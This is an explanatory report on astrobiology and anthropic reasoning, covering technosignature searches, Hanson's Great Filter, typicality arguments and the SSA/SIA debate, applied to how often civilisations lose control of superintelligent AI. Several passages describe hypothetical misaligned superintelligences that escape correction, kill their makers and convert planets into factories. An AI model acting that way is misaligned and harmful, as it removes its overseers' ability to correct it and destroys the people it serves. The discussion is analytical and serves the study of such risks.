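# Is humanity typical among technological civilisations, and how common is misaligned superintelligence?

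## The question and the terms it needs

Humanity is the only known technological civilisation. Astronomers have searched for others since 1960 and found none. Over the last few decades, that search has also led people to ask how often other civilisations, if they exist, build artificial intelligence that surpasses them and then lose control of it. It is unclear whether anyone on Earth can tell, since humanity is the only example and its own outcome is still undecided.

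People ask partly because the answer is evidence about humanity's own risk. If nearly every civilisation that builds such an AI loses control of it, humanity needs some reason to expect better. The answer also helps predict whether, if humanity fails, a luckier civilisation might still make good use of the rest of the universe.

In this report, a human-stage civilisation is one that has roughly humanity's present level of technology and has not yet spread beyond its home system. Sending a few probes past the planets, as humanity has, does not count as spreading. A superintelligence is an AI, or a system of AIs, far more capable than its makers at nearly every task that matters. Humanity has not built one but may soon. A misaligned superintelligence is one that pursues goals its makers would reject and can no longer correct.

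Under that last definition, an AI with bad goals does not yet count if its makers can still retrain it or switch it off. Its goals are also judged by what its makers wanted. If a species of conquerors builds a superintelligence that conquers on their behalf as they hoped, the AI is aligned, even though humans would find the result appalling. The number of misaligned superintelligences is therefore not the number of hostile neighbours. Misalignment does not require malice either, since an AI that covers its makers' planet with factories because they gave it faulty instructions is also misaligned.

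An expanding civilisation is one that spreads between stars or galaxies and uses their resources on a large scale. The term includes an AI that has replaced its makers and spreads in this way.

### The empty sky

Grimaldi (2026), in *Undetected Past Contacts with Technological Species*, counts more than 200 searches for alien technology since the first in 1960, most of them for artificial radio signals. None has produced a confirmed detection. The most comprehensive programme, Breakthrough Listen, started in 2015 with a ten-year commitment of $100 million. Its best-known candidate was a narrow radio signal from the direction of Proxima Centauri, the nearest star to the Sun. MacMahon and Czech (2026), in *The First Decade of Breakthrough Listen*, report that the signal passed every check the team had at the time. The team then found similar signals in data recorded while the telescope was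 pointing elsewhere, and concluded that the signal came from human technology.

Searches for alien technology keep getting bigger. On 1 December 2026 astronomers published a search of 18 distant galaxy clusters, which together hold around two trillion stars, and again they found nothing, according to Portal Vigília's *Cientistas intensificam a busca por tecnoassinaturas alienígenas no Cosmos* (2026). That rules out less than the number of stars suggests. The search would have missed a copy of present-day Earth in one of those clusters, and its statistical limits assume a transmitter that looks about 130 times as powerful as the Sun's entire output. A tightly focused beam could look that bright using far less energy, but only to observers in its path.

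The limits are tighter for nearby stars. *A Wideband Technosignature Search of 210,191 Nearby Main-sequence Stars* (2026) covers stars within about 330 light years and reports no convincing candidates. *Simulating the Stellar Bycatch* (2025) includes stars up to about 80,000 light years away, but sets its limit only for those within about 8,000. Within that distance, no more than about 1 in 100,000 star systems has a powerful radio transmitter that is nearly always on. The Milky Way has about 100 billion stars, so if the same limit held throughout the galaxy, there could still be about a million such transmitters, plus any number of civilisations without one. This is why Grimaldi treats the lack of detections as an upper limit on detectable activity and not as evidence that humanity is alone.

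Nobody seems to have come to Earth, an older observation that does not depend on anyone broadcasting. The physicist Enrico Fermi asked over lunch in 1950 where everybody was, and the puzzle has been called "Fermi's paradox" since. *Fermi's Paradox* (Ćirković, 2009) puts the time needed to settle the whole galaxy at between one million and 100 million years. Earth is about 4.5 billion years old, and by the calculations cited in that paper, the typical Earth-like planet in the Milky Way is nearly two billion years older. A civilisation with a head start of that size would have had time to reach Earth many times over.

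Some writers in the 1970s and 1980s concluded from this that humanity is alone. Vidal, Fields and colleagues (2026), in *The Search for Technosignatures*, call the inference flawed because people have barely begun to look for alien probes or traces of past visits, even within the Solar System. That objection seems right for small probes and old debris. It is weaker for civilisations that dismantle planets for raw material, because we would presumably have noticed if one had dismantled a planet such as Jupiter.

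### The Great Filter

The economist Robin Hanson (1998), in *The Great Filter*, built an argument about humanity's future on exactly that kind of absence. Hanson set out a path of nine steps from lifeless matter to an expanding civilisation:

1. the right star system
2. something that reproduces, such as RNA
3. simple single cells
4. complex single cells
5. sexual reproduction
6. many-celled life
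7. tool-using animals with big brains
8. the point where humanity is now
9. expansion into space

Biologists have a plausible story for each of the early steps, and technological optimists have one for the last. But if every step were as easy as its story suggests, some of the vast number of stars in the past universe would have produced expanding civilisations. These would be hard to miss, because they would have dismantled stars or enclosed them to collect their light. Yet astronomers can explain nearly everything they see with ordinary lifeless physics, so at least one step must be much harder than it looks. Hanson uses the name "Great Filter" for whatever makes the whole path so improbable.

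The barrier has to be enormous because the observable universe holds roughly 10<sup>22</sup> stars. If it stopped all but one star system in a billion, trillions of expanding civilisations would remain. Several smaller barriers could combine to have this effect. Hanson suggested about eleven difficult steps (a finer division of the path), each cutting the odds by a factor of a hundred on average. Together they leave one chance in 10<sup>22</sup>.

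How worrying the filter is depends on whether it is early, meaning before the human stage, or late, meaning after it. Let N be the number of human-stage civilisations that have arisen in the region from which an expansion would have reached Earth by now. Let q, the expansion probability, be the chance that any one of them gives rise to an expanding civilisation, whether its makers or their AI is in charge. Hanson's condition is that the expected number of arrivals, N × q, cannot be much more than one. The absence of arrivals limits only this product. If life or intelligence is so rare that N is about one, q could take any value, and humanity's prospects are open. If N is a billion, q is at most around one in a billion, and humanity is presumably one of the billion. In an earlier mailing-list exchange, *Re: The Great Filter*, Hanson (1996) calculated that in the extreme case, where the filter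 lies ahead of us, humanity has about one chance in 10<sup>20</sup> of ever starting an expansion.

This means that finding life elsewhere, though good news for biologists, would be bad news for humanity. In *Where Are They?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2008) hoped that space probes would find Mars completely sterile. If life had started independently on two planets around the same star, it must start easily, which would rule out one candidate for an early filter. A vertebrate fossil would be far worse news than bacteria, because it would also rule out most of the other early candidates and leave most of the filter ahead of us.

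A late filter also has to stop almost every civilisation. Bostrom argued that asteroid strikes could not do this, because some civilisations would get lucky and a single survivor could fill a galaxy. A better candidate would be a technology that almost every civilisation discovers and that destroys nearly all of them. Bostrom's list of possible catastrophes includes nuclear war, engineered germs and superintelligent AI with destructive goals. AI is a doubtful explanation for the empty sky, though, since an AI that destroyed its makers might expand in their place.

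The argument assumes that expansion is feasible and that its results would be visible. Hanson considered ways in which either assumption might fail. Travel between the stars may be much harder than it looks, in which case q is low for everyone, but the reason is fairly harmless because civilisations survive at home. Or very advanced engineering may happen to look like nature. Hanson thought these possibilities less likely than a run of very hard steps in biology, and put most of the filter there, in the past. A late filter could be harmless, although people often assume that it means extinction.

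### Three senses of "common"

The usual way to handle a number that nobody can observe is to break it into factors. The astronomer Frank Drake did this for a meeting in 1961, with a chain of terms that runs from the rate at which stars form to the length of time for which a civilisation sends out signals. The same approach works here. The expected number of misaligned superintelligences in a region is

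N × b × m

where N is the number of human-stage civilisations that arise there, b is the fraction of those that go on to build superintelligence, and m is the misalignment rate: of the civilisations that build superintelligence, the fraction whose superintelligence is misaligned. Drake's equation gives the number of civilisations that are detectable at a given moment, so it needs a term for how long they last. N here counts every civilisation that reaches the human stage during whatever period one cares about, including the ones that have since disappeared.

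Vidal and colleagues warn against assuming that nobody can study the later factors in Drake's equation until the earlier ones are settled. The same warning applies here, because a researcher can learn a good deal about why an AI ends up with the wrong goals, and so about m, without knowing how many planets have life. But that evidence comes from one species, and applying it to others requires something like the principle of mediocrity, the rule that we should assume we are typical unless there is evidence to the contrary. Estimates of N must also account for the fact that everyone who asks about it lives on a planet where a civilisation arose. Philosophers disagree about how to correct for this, and two of the rival rules are the Self-Sampling Assumption and the Self-Indication Assumption.

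"Misaligned superintelligence is common" can mean at least three things. It can mean that m is high, so most civilisations that build superintelligence lose control of it. It can mean that N × b × m is large, so a given region contains many misaligned superintelligences. Or it can mean that misaligned superintelligences control a large share of the universe's resources, however many of them there are. Someone worried about humanity's own chances mostly needs to know m, while someone asking what happens to everything else if humanity fails needs to know the share of resources.

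A region with a high rate of misalignment can have far fewer misaligned superintelligences than a region with a low rate. Suppose b = 1, so that every human-stage civilisation eventually builds superintelligence, and compare two regions of equal size. In the first, N is 0.001, or about one human-stage civilisation per thousand such regions, and m is 0.9. The expected number of misaligned superintelligences is 0.001 × 1 × 0.9, or about 0.001. In the second, N is 1,000,000 and m is 0.01, so the expected number is 10,000. The second region's m is ninety times lower, but its expected number of misaligned superintelligences is about eleven million times higher.

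(The regions have to be far away because any region that includes Earth already has one human-stage civilisation in it. An N of 0.001 is an average over places picked without knowing who lives there.)

The share of resources depends on how far each civilisation or AI spreads, which the product leaves out. Vidal and colleagues count this among the blind spots of Drake's equation, which treats civilisations as if they stayed on their planets, even though a single one that lasted long enough and spread across a galaxy could outweigh all the other factors. Suppose that 100 civilisations build superintelligence and ten of them lose control of it, a misalignment rate of 10 per cent. If each of the ten misaligned superintelligences takes over 1,000 star systems and each of the other 90 civilisations settles ten, the misaligned ones hold about 92 per cent of all claimed systems. If the misaligned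 superintelligences instead take ten systems each and the other civilisations settle 1,000 each, the misaligned share is about 0.1 per cent.

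## What it means to call humanity typical

Any guess about other civilisations' AI relies on the principle of mediocrity. In *Prediction and explanation in the multiverse*, the cosmologists Garriga and Vilenkin (2007) say that people should assume they are typical "in any class that we belong to" unless they have evidence to the contrary. Applying the principle requires choosing a group (the reference class), a property that varies among its members, and the range around the middle that counts as typical, often the middle 95 per cent. Changing any of these choices can turn an ordinary fact about humanity into an extraordinary one.

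### Where the principle comes from

The principle started as a claim about location. Copernicus argued that the Earth is one planet among several, and later astronomers found that the Sun is one star among billions. In 1961 the astronomer Sebastian von Hoerner applied the idea to aliens, assuming that anything that looks peculiar about humanity is really one case of many and is probably average (quoted in Corbet 2025, *A Less Terrifying Universe?*). Cosmologists later extended the principle from humanity's position in space to the values that humanity measures there, such as the density of the universe (*Open universes, inflation, and the anthropic principle*). *Predictions from Quantum Cosmology* treats our civilisation as a random pick from all the civilisations in a multiverse, a collection of regions whose physical constants differ.

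This kind of reasoning has one famous success, a prediction of roughly how much dark energy, the energy of empty space, astronomers would find. Too much dark energy would have driven matter apart before it could form galaxies. Most galaxies, and so presumably most observers, should therefore be in regions with about as much dark energy as there was matter when galaxies formed. Astronomers detected roughly that amount in the late 1990s. Vilenkin writes in *The Principle of Mediocrity* (2011) that this persuaded many physicists who had not taken the idea seriously.

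Vilenkin defends the principle as a good way to bet. Suppose the organisers of a meeting put a white or black hat on every guest. You can't see your own, but you can see that 80 per cent of the others are white. If every guest bets on white, 80 per cent of them win. If they all toss coins instead, half of them win.

The guests can see every hat but their own, whereas someone asking about civilisations knows only the colour of their own hat and has to guess the rest. The bet still has some merit, because if 80 per cent of the hats in a room are white, 80 per cent of the guests who guess "most hats are like mine" are right. The bet fails if something about the moment of guessing makes everyone's hat look the same, which becomes a serious problem when the property is age.

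### Typical in one respect, unusual in another

Typicality is easiest to judge for location, because the universe looks much the same everywhere on very large scales, so astronomers can describe an average region and compare ours with it. Even then, the answer depends on the comparison group. The Sun is more massive than about 95 per cent of stars, but its mass is close to the middle for stars most likely to host a technological species.

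A planet in a typical location need not have typical biology. In 1698 the astronomer Christiaan Huygens reasoned that since the Earth is a planet like the others, the others should also have inhabitants, and some clear liquid that served them as water. *Are We Typical?* (Hartle and Srednicki, 2007) gives this as an example of a good scientist reaching the wrong answer by assuming that the Earth is typical.

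If individual humans are typical of intelligent beings, our species may also be unusually small-bodied and populous. *The Size Distribution of Inhabited Planets* (Simpson, 2015) starts from the fact that large animals live at lower population densities than small ones. A random intelligent being therefore probably belongs to one of the more populous species, which tend to be small-bodied. Simpson's model puts the median intelligent species at 314 kilograms, about the weight of a polar bear. The figure depends on how much body size varies across species that nobody has seen, but the direction of the effect is plausible.

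Whether humanity is typical in its technological age is a separate question. Corbet uses mediocrity to argue that the galaxy has a modest number of civilisations, very loosely 100,000, whose technology levels off not far above ours. If they typically last much longer than humans have had advanced technology, nearly all of them have already reached that plateau. Humanity has not, so its technological age would be very untypical even though its future would be typical.

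The misalignment rate depends mostly on what a species values and how it builds AI. A species could have an average star, body and age and still be far more careful or reckless than most, so we can't tell from astronomy or biology whether it is typical in how careful it is.

### Whitmire's argument from being first and early

In 1993 the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott used typicality to predict how long things last. If the present is a random moment in something's life, there is a 95 per cent chance that it falls in the middle 95 per cent of that life, in which case the total lifetime is between about 1.03 and 40 times the present age. By this reasoning, a 100-year-old technological civilisation should last no more than 4,000 years in total.

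*The Noonday Argument* (Lacki 2021) parodies the argument that humanity is unlikely to be at the edge of its history. By the same reasoning, humanity is equally unlikely to be right at the centre. Since about 109 billion people have been born so far, we can be 95 per cent confident that the number still to come is not between 98 and 119 billion, though it could be zero or countless trillions. Both calculations are valid if the present is a random moment, so such an interval mostly reflects which possibilities someone chose to exclude. Lacki argues that any real force these arguments have comes from the Self-Sampling Assumption, which treats each person as a random draw from a group of observers.

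The astrophysicist Whitmire (2017), in *Implication of our technological species being first and early*, applies typicality to whole species. In this argument a technological species is a biological species that has electronic devices and can significantly change its planet's environment. By that definition humanity is about 100 years old. The reference class is all such species alive now, and Whitmire assumes that there are at least a hundred or so. The argument goes like this:

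1. Humanity is the first technological species on its planet.
2. Humanity is early in its technological life.
3. Humanity is typical of living technological species in both respects.
4. So most of these species are the first on their planets, and most are young.
5. So most of them die out soon after becoming technological, and their planets' biospheres die with them.

Whitmire's conclusion about biospheres rests on humanity being the first technological species on Earth. Land animals appeared about 360 million years ago and the forerunners of primates about 60 million years ago, and Whitmire expects the land to stay habitable for another 1.3 billion years. Dividing the time from each of those dates to the end of habitability by the time evolution took to produce humans gives between 4.6 and 23 opportunities for a technological species to arise. If such species kept dying out and left the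 rest of life intact, a planet could have many in succession, and most would not be first. So if humanity is typical in being first, something must prevent successors. Whitmire suggests that a technological species' extinction wrecks the biosphere, for instance through the loss of atmospheric oxygen, so badly that evolution has no time to start again.

Whitmire puts this into Bayes' formula, the standard rule for updating a probability on evidence. The hypothesis that a technological species destroys its biosphere when it goes extinct starts at even odds. If it is true, humanity was certain to be first, and if it is false, humanity had a one in N chance of being first, where N is the number of opportunities. The updated probability of the hypothesis is N/(N + 1), which is 0.82 for N = 4.6 and 0.96 for N = 23.

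The calculation leaves out the possibility that technological species are so rare that hardly any planet produces even one. All of them would then be first, and no biosphere would have to die. Whitmire sets this aside because a rare event should come late in the time available, whereas humanity arrived in the first 4 to 22 per cent of it. That is a weak reason if only one rare step was involved. A single rare event, given that it happens at all, is equally likely at any point in the period, so it has a 22 per cent chance of falling in the first 22 per cent. (A series of rare steps would tend to finish late, so humanity's early arrival counts for more against that.)

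The short lifetime follows from humanity having become technological only recently. If humanity is typical, its technological age of 100 years should fall in the middle 95 per cent of the ages of living technological species. Whitmire first assumes a bell curve with a mean of 100 years and a standard deviation of up to 100 years, which puts nearly all species within 200 years of humanity's present age. Because ages cannot be negative but have no upper limit, Whitmire widens the range to about 500 years. If ages are instead spread evenly from zero to some maximum, the maximum can be at most 4,000 years, because 100 is 2.5 per cent of 4,000. An even spread up to a billion years would put humanity among the youngest one in ten million.

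Whitmire used to draw the opposite conclusion from the same fact. For decades, according to the University of Arkansas' *The Implications of Cosmic Silence* (2017), Whitmire told astronomy students that humans must be "the dumbest guys in the galaxy", because other civilisations could be millions or billions of years ahead. That reasoning assumed that civilisations last, and inferred that humanity is unusual. Whitmire later started from the assumption that humanity is typical, and inferred that civilisations don't last.

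The assumption is also much stronger than it looks. Whitmire allows that a few species might live very long, as in his example where 99 per cent last 100 years and 1 per cent last a billion. But the reference class is species alive at the same time, and almost all of those would belong to the long-lived 1 per cent, because the others vanish so quickly. If species arise at a steady rate, only about one living species in 100,000 would be as young as humanity. For humanity to fall within the middle 95 per cent, no more than about four species in a million could last a billion years. That requires a late Great Filter that stops all but one species in 250,000, and the evidence for it is one species' age plus the assumption that this age is typical.

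### The selection effect of youth

The obvious objection is that a species is likely to ask this question as soon as it can, while it is young. A species with 100 years to live and one with a billion would do the same calculation at the same age and get the same answer. Whitmire already noted in 2017 that anyone who repeats the calculation in 1,000 years will get a limit of about 5,000 years, and anyone who repeats it in a million years will get about five million.

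Whitmire (2018) replied in a follow-up letter, also called *Implication of our technological species being first and early*, that the objection implicitly narrows the reference class to young technological species. In Whitmire's view, humanity is typical of those by definition, so the observation is true but uninteresting, and we can still assume that humanity is typical of the larger class too. In one of Whitmire's analogies, university students are all between 18 and 22, say, but their ages also fall within the middle 95 per cent of the whole population.

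This reply doesn't work very well. Students are a normal age for humans because humans live for about 80 years, which we know from observing human lifespans. If people lived for a million years, a 20-year-old would in effect be an infant, and Whitmire concedes that infants would be a counterexample. Nobody knows which case applies to technological species, since that is what the argument is supposed to establish. The objection also doesn't need the smaller class. If every species first does the calculation at about 100 years old, then doing it at 100 is no evidence about how long species last.

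Olum's *Conflict between anthropic reasoning and observation*, however, objects to a similar excuse, that only small civilisations wonder about the size of civilisations. By the same reasoning, physicists who had not yet found the Higgs particle could have compared themselves only with other physicists who hadn't found it, and their failure to find it would never have counted against any theory of its mass. Also, a species that lasts a billion years contains far more people who live late than people who live early, so a random person should be surprised to be early, although a random species doing the calculation for the first time should not be. The dispute therefore depends on whether we are supposed to be a random example of a person or of a species.

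### A species replaced by its own AI

Whitmire's definition covers only biological species, on the grounds that humanity would be atypical if most technological species were non-biological. Whitmire therefore relies partly on the principle of mediocrity to choose the group, and then applies the principle to that group.

Suppose a species builds a misaligned superintelligence 150 years after its first radios. The AI kills everybody, covers the planet with factories and lasts for a billion years. Whitmire would count this as a species that died young and took its biosphere with it, as the argument predicts. If the members of another species gradually and willingly move their minds into computers, they also leave the reference class, although nobody has died. The members of a third species build a superintelligence that does what they want, and they stay biological. They remain in the class,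 and if they last long enough, they count against Whitmire's conclusion.

Even if every step of the argument is right, it supports only the claim that species rarely stay both technological and biological for long. The misalignment rate could still be anything from zero to one. The argument places no limit on AI successors, because the word "biological" in the definition excludes them from the class. Without that word, humanity could be typical only if such successors were uncommon, either because few species produce them or because they don't last.

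### Objections to the principle itself

The physicist Smolin, in *Scientific alternatives to the anthropic principle*, calls the principle that we are typical "vacuous" until someone specifies the group. Everyone is typical of some groups and not of others. Smolin, for example, doesn't live in the world's most populous city or country, or belong to its largest ethnic group. The dark energy prediction also depends on the choice of group. If only dark energy varies between universes, the chance of a value as low as the observed one is around 10 per cent. If the unevenness of matter in the early universe also varies, the chance falls to about one in 10,000. Smolin adds that anyone who assumed a thousand years ago that they were near the middle of human history would have been wrong, and that this is true of every case we can check. This proves less than it seems to, because nobody will be around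 later to check the assumption for people who live near the end of history.

Garriga and Vilenkin reply that the ideal reference class is all observers who have exactly the same information. Wider classes are practical substitutes, which people should narrow as they learn more. The ideal class makes sense when a physical theory predicts what those observers will see next. It is less useful for learning about civilisations unlike ours, since it leaves them out. Whitmire gives the example of a 1999 Acura, which is sure to be typical of 1999 Acuras. Anyone who uses it to learn about cars in general has to risk assuming that it is typical of them too.

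Ćirković and Balbi (2019), in *Copernicanism and the Typicality in Time*, object specifically to typicality in time. To call a quantity typical in space, astronomers average it over larger and larger volumes and check that the local value is close to the result. The equivalent for time would be

⟨A⟩ = lim (1/t) ∫<sub>0</sub><sup>t</sup> A(t′) dt′, as t approaches the end of time,

where A is the quantity in question, and this average often doesn't exist or is useless. Take the rate at which stars form. Galaxies are using up their gas and will eventually stop making stars, while time, as far as anyone knows, goes on without limit. The average rate over all time is therefore zero, and any period in which stars are forming, including this one, is atypical. Future civilisations might also rearrange matter on a large scale, which nobody can predict. Ćirković and Balbi compare the assumption that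 the present is typical to leaving a football match at half-time because the score so far seems typical enough.

They do allow claims about a limited period, such as the era of star formation, if someone knows how conditions change during it. Their objection applies only partly to Whitmire's argument, because he compares species that are alive at the same time. His argument still assumes that new species have been appearing fairly steadily. If they had all appeared in the last few centuries, they would all be young however long they were going to last. Such a burst seems very unlikely, so the objection weakens Gott's argument more than Whitmire's.

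Hartle and Srednicki go further and deny that anyone should assume typicality without evidence. They imagine two theories, one in which intelligent beings in Jupiter's atmosphere vastly outnumber humans and one in which Jupiter is empty. Under the first theory humans are not typical of the solar system's intelligent beings, so someone committed to typicality would reject it without observing Jupiter. Hartle and Srednicki find this absurd. The mistake, which they call the "selection fallacy", is to multiply the probability of the first theory by H/(H + J), the human share of all intelligent beings, as if somebody had picked one being at random and it happened to be human. No such selection took place; some beings on Earth noticed that they exist, and whether Jupiter is inhabited has no bearing on that. People may still prefer theories that make them typical, but they should say openly that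 they started with this preference.

In *Typicality Defended*, the physicist Page (2007) agrees that nobody picked us at random and that a theory can be true even if it makes us atypical, but disagrees about what counts as the evidence. Suppose a theory predicts 1,000 regions with one observer each, where one observer sees red and 999 see blue. If the evidence is "someone sees red", the theory predicts it with certainty, so seeing red does not count against the theory. In a big enough universe, almost any theory would then fit almost any observation. Page would use "I see red" as the evidence, which has a probability of 0.001 under this theory. The probabilities of all the things an observer might see must add up to one, so a theory under which our observations are rare gives them a low probability, which counts against the theory.

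Page seems right, at least for very large universes, where observations could otherwise hardly distinguish one theory from another. The Jupiter example still needs an answer, and Garriga and Vilenkin's depends on a disputed rule, the Self-Indication Assumption. This rule gives a theory extra weight in proportion to the number of observers it predicts, here a factor of (H + J)/H. That exactly cancels the penalty, so people still have to observe Jupiter to decide between the theories.

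The assumption that we are typical can also be tested. *Three Aspects of Typicality in Multiverse Cosmology* (2016) describes a later scheme by Srednicki and Hartle in which data count for or against a theory paired with an assumption about how typical we are. *Testing typicality in multiverse cosmology* (2015) applies this scheme to simple models. With the theory held fixed, assuming typicality makes our observations more probable. When both the theory and the assumption can vary, the pair that makes our observations most probable doesn't always assume typicality.

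Nobody can run such a test for other civilisations' AI yet, because no theory predicts how many species build AI in which ways. The assumption of typicality is therefore little more than a starting guess. It's reasonable in the absence of anything better, but a modest amount of evidence about why AI systems become misaligned should be enough to override it.

*The Log Log Prior for the Frequency of Extraterrestrial Intelligences* (Lacki, 2016) proposes a much weaker principle that is easier to defend. This "Weak Copernican Principle" is that humanity arose through physical processes which have some chance, however small, of producing intelligence independently elsewhere. It could be false, for instance if we live in a simulation whose designers put life on exactly one planet, but it holds even if the chance per star is one in 10<sup>100</sup>. If humanity does lose control of a superintelligence,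 similar reasoning suggests that the same thing can happen elsewhere, and that in a large enough universe it does. We can't infer from this whether it happens to most civilisations or almost none.

### Counting civilisations, people and energy

A numerical example illustrates how much depends on the choice of group. Olum imagines civilisations that have filled their galaxies. If a galaxy has a billion suitable planets, each with ten billion people (about as many as Earth), its civilisation has 10<sup>19</sup> members. Olum conservatively assumes that 90 per cent of civilisations are still small.

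Suppose there are 1,000 civilisations, of which 900 are at the human stage and 100 have each filled a galaxy. Each large civilisation captures all the light of a billion stars. Each small one captures as much light as an Earth-like planet absorbs, about a billionth of its star's output, which is a generous assumption.

| What one counts | Share belonging to human-stage civilisations |
|---|---|
| Civilisations | 90 per cent |
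| Individuals, with ten billion on every settled planet | About 1 in 100 million |
| Individuals, if large civilisations have one AI mind per planet | About 99 per cent |
| Energy used | Less than 1 in 10<sup>17</sup> |

Humanity is an ordinary civilisation here, and its energy use is negligible. Whether individual humans are typical depends on how many minds the large civilisations contain. If AI has replaced its makers, that number depends on whether an AI that runs a whole planet counts as one individual or ten billion.

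Olum counts individuals and finds a contradiction. A random individual should expect to live in a galaxy-wide civilisation, but we don't. Either fewer than about one civilisation in a billion ever grows that large, or something is wrong with the reasoning. Counting civilisations instead would avoid the contradiction, but Olum doubts that this is the right approach. Olum's example is an experiment that puts people into groups of 10 or 1,000, with equal numbers of groups of each size. Each participant should expect to be in a large group, even if the group later discusses the matter and acts as one.

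Garriga and Vilenkin think that both counts can be right, for different people. In their example, half of all civilisations have a large population L and half a small population S, each has exactly one astronomer, and nobody knows which kind they live in. Astronomers should put the chance of living in a large civilisation at 1/2, because half of them do. Ordinary citizens should put it at L/(L + S), because that is the share of citizens who live in large civilisations.

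The misalignment rate should count each civilisation once, whatever its population. But several arguments for typicality start from a random individual, and random individuals tend to come from unusually populous civilisations. In one version of Simpson's model, the Earth's seven billion people are typical individuals, while the median civilisation has only 15 million members. If populous species build AI differently from less populous ones, perhaps because they have more rival developers, then humanity's experience is a biased guide to the misalignment rate even if every human is a typical individual.

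## What our own existence can and cannot tell us

Observers should not expect to be in a typical place in the universe. As Ćirković points out, a random point almost certainly lies in the empty space between galaxies, where nobody lives. Observers only find themselves in places where observers can exist, and philosophers call the resulting bias in their evidence an observation selection effect.

Bostrom (2002), in *Anthropic Bias*, introduces the idea with a fishing net. If small fish slip through your net, catching a hundred fish that are all longer than six inches doesn't show that the pond has no small fish. Similarly, the fact that intelligent life evolved on Earth, the only planet we know well, doesn't show that it usually evolves on planets like ours. Even if it evolves on only one suitable planet in a trillion, everyone who asks how often it evolves lives on a planet where it did.

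A larger sample of planets with intelligent life wouldn't help. Bostrom imagines contacting every intelligent species in the universe by telepathy and asking whether intelligent life had evolved on its planet. They would all say yes, so unless we counted the replies, we would learn nothing about how often intelligent life evolves.

Our existence does rule something out, namely that intelligence is so improbable that it should not have arisen anywhere. Suppose there are S suitable planets and each has a chance p of producing observers. The chance that at least one of them does so is

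1 − (1 − p)<sup>S</sup>

*On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (Brewer, Lewis and Goodman, 2026) concludes that this is all the evidence our existence provides about p. If there were a million planets, this evidence would count heavily against values of p far below one in a million, but it wouldn't help us distinguish one in a thousand from one in two. The real number of planets is much larger, and the universe may extend far beyond what we can see, so the lower limit on p is extremely low.

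### Two rules for counting observers

Other writers think we can learn more than this from our own existence. The disagreement is mostly between the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA) and the Self-Indication Assumption (SIA), both of which Bostrom describes in his book. SSA treats you as a random pick from the observers in your reference class who actually exist, while SIA also treats your existence as evidence that many observers exist.

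To write these as formulas, let P(w) be the probability of a possible world w before you take your own existence into account. Let E(w) be the number of observers in that world who have the same evidence as you, and R(w) the number in your reference class. The updated probabilities are then proportional to

SSA: P(w) × E(w) / R(w)

SIA: P(w) × E(w)

and you rescale them so that they add up to one. (Bostrom originally defined SIA as a supplement to SSA, an extra factor that cancels R(w). Most later writers use the name for the combined rule, as here.)

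Olson (2020), in *On the Likelihood of Observing Extragalactic Civilizations*, explains the difference between SSA and SIA by what would have happened if we were not the ones with this evidence. Under SSA, the random pick would have landed on another member of the class. Under SIA, we would not exist at all, so a world that produces many civilisations like ours was more likely to produce us.

In a simple example, a fair coin decides whether the universe holds one human-stage civilisation or 1,000, and no civilisation can tell how many others there are. Each civilisation counts as one observer, and the reference class is all human-stage civilisations. The self-sampling assumption (SSA) multiplies the prior probability of each universe by the fraction of its reference class that is in our situation. That fraction is 1 in both universes, so the odds stay even. The self-indication assumption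 (SIA) multiplies the prior by the number of observers in our situation, which gives weights of ½ × 1 and ½ × 1,000. The probability of the universe with 1,000 civilisations is then 1,000/1,001, or about 99.9 per cent.

The case for SIA is easier to see in a puzzle called Sleeping Beauty. Experimenters put Beauty to sleep on Sunday, toss a fair coin and wake her on Monday. If the coin landed heads, the experiment ends there. If it landed tails, they erase her memory of Monday and wake her again on Tuesday. Each time she wakes, what probability should she give to heads?

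She always knew that she would wake up, so it seems that she has learned nothing and should say a half, which is the SSA answer. But if the experimenters repeat this many times, only a third of awakenings follow heads, so it also seems that she should say a third, which is the SIA answer. *Inference by Multiple Identical Observers* (2024) calls these the "halfer" and "thirder" conclusions. Armstrong (2011) points out in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* that long-run frequencies can't settle the matter. Half of the experiments and a third of the awakenings involve heads, and the puzzle is whether to count experiments or awakenings.

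### How the reference class changes the answer

The even odds under SSA depend on the reference class containing only human-stage civilisations. Bostrom lists several kinds of being that may or may not belong in it, including chimpanzees, Neanderthals and superintelligent computers. Superintelligent computers matter a lot here because a universe with many human-stage civilisations may also contain many AIs that replaced them.

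Suppose that 999 AI civilisations exist whichever way the coin lands, and that they belong in the reference class. Human-stage civilisations then make up a thousandth of the class in the lonely universe, which has one of them, and about half in the crowded universe, which has 1,000. Being at the human stage is about 500 times more likely in the crowded universe, so SSA gives nearly the same answer as SIA. Now suppose instead that the crowded universe has 9,000 AI civilisations and the lonely one has none. Human-stage civilisations are then the whole class in the lonely universe but only a tenth of it in the crowded one, so SSA favours the lonely universe by ten to one.

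| Rule and reference class | Probability of 1,000 human-stage civilisations |
|---|---|
| SSA, human-stage civilisations only | 50 per cent |
| SSA, with 999 AI civilisations that exist either way | About 99.8 per cent |
| SSA, with 9,000 AI civilisations that exist only in the crowded universe | About 9 per cent |
| SIA, with any of these classes | About 99.9 per cent |

SIA avoids the problem because R(w) doesn't appear in its formula. It still depends on how many observers share our evidence, but that number is a fact about the world, regardless of whom we choose to compare ourselves with.

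Brewer and colleagues argue that the reference class problem is only apparent and goes away if one thinks in proportions instead of head counts. In their example, Alice was born in Wales and wants to know how the populations of Wales and the United States compare. If her reference class is the people of those two countries, her birthplace favours a high Welsh share of their combined population. She might instead use everyone in the United Kingdom and North America. The Welsh share of this larger group is the Welsh share of the two countries multiplied by the two countries' share of the larger group. Her birthplace therefore bears on the Welsh share of the two countries in the same way as before.

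This works well as long as the two shares are unrelated, but in the table they are related because the same coin determines the number of human-stage civilisations and, in one case, the number of AI civilisations. We still have to decide whether the AIs belong in the class, and that choice changes the answer from 9 per cent to 50 per cent.

### The presumptuous philosopher

Bostrom's best-known objection to SIA is a story set in 2100. Physicists have narrowed the search for a final theory to two candidates that look equally plausible. One implies that the universe contains a trillion trillion observers, and the other implies a trillion times as many. The physicists are about to run a simple experiment to decide between the theories when a philosopher tells them the experiment is unnecessary, because the theory with more observers is already a trillion times more likely to be true.

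Evidence would also do little to correct the philosopher. If the experiment favoured the smaller universe and had only a one in a billion chance of being wrong, SIA would still favour the larger universe by about a thousand to one. Under SIA, anyone who starts with even a tiny probability that there are infinitely many observers must become certain of it. Bostrom thinks that whether the universe is infinite is a scientific question, which nobody can settle just by noticing that they exist.

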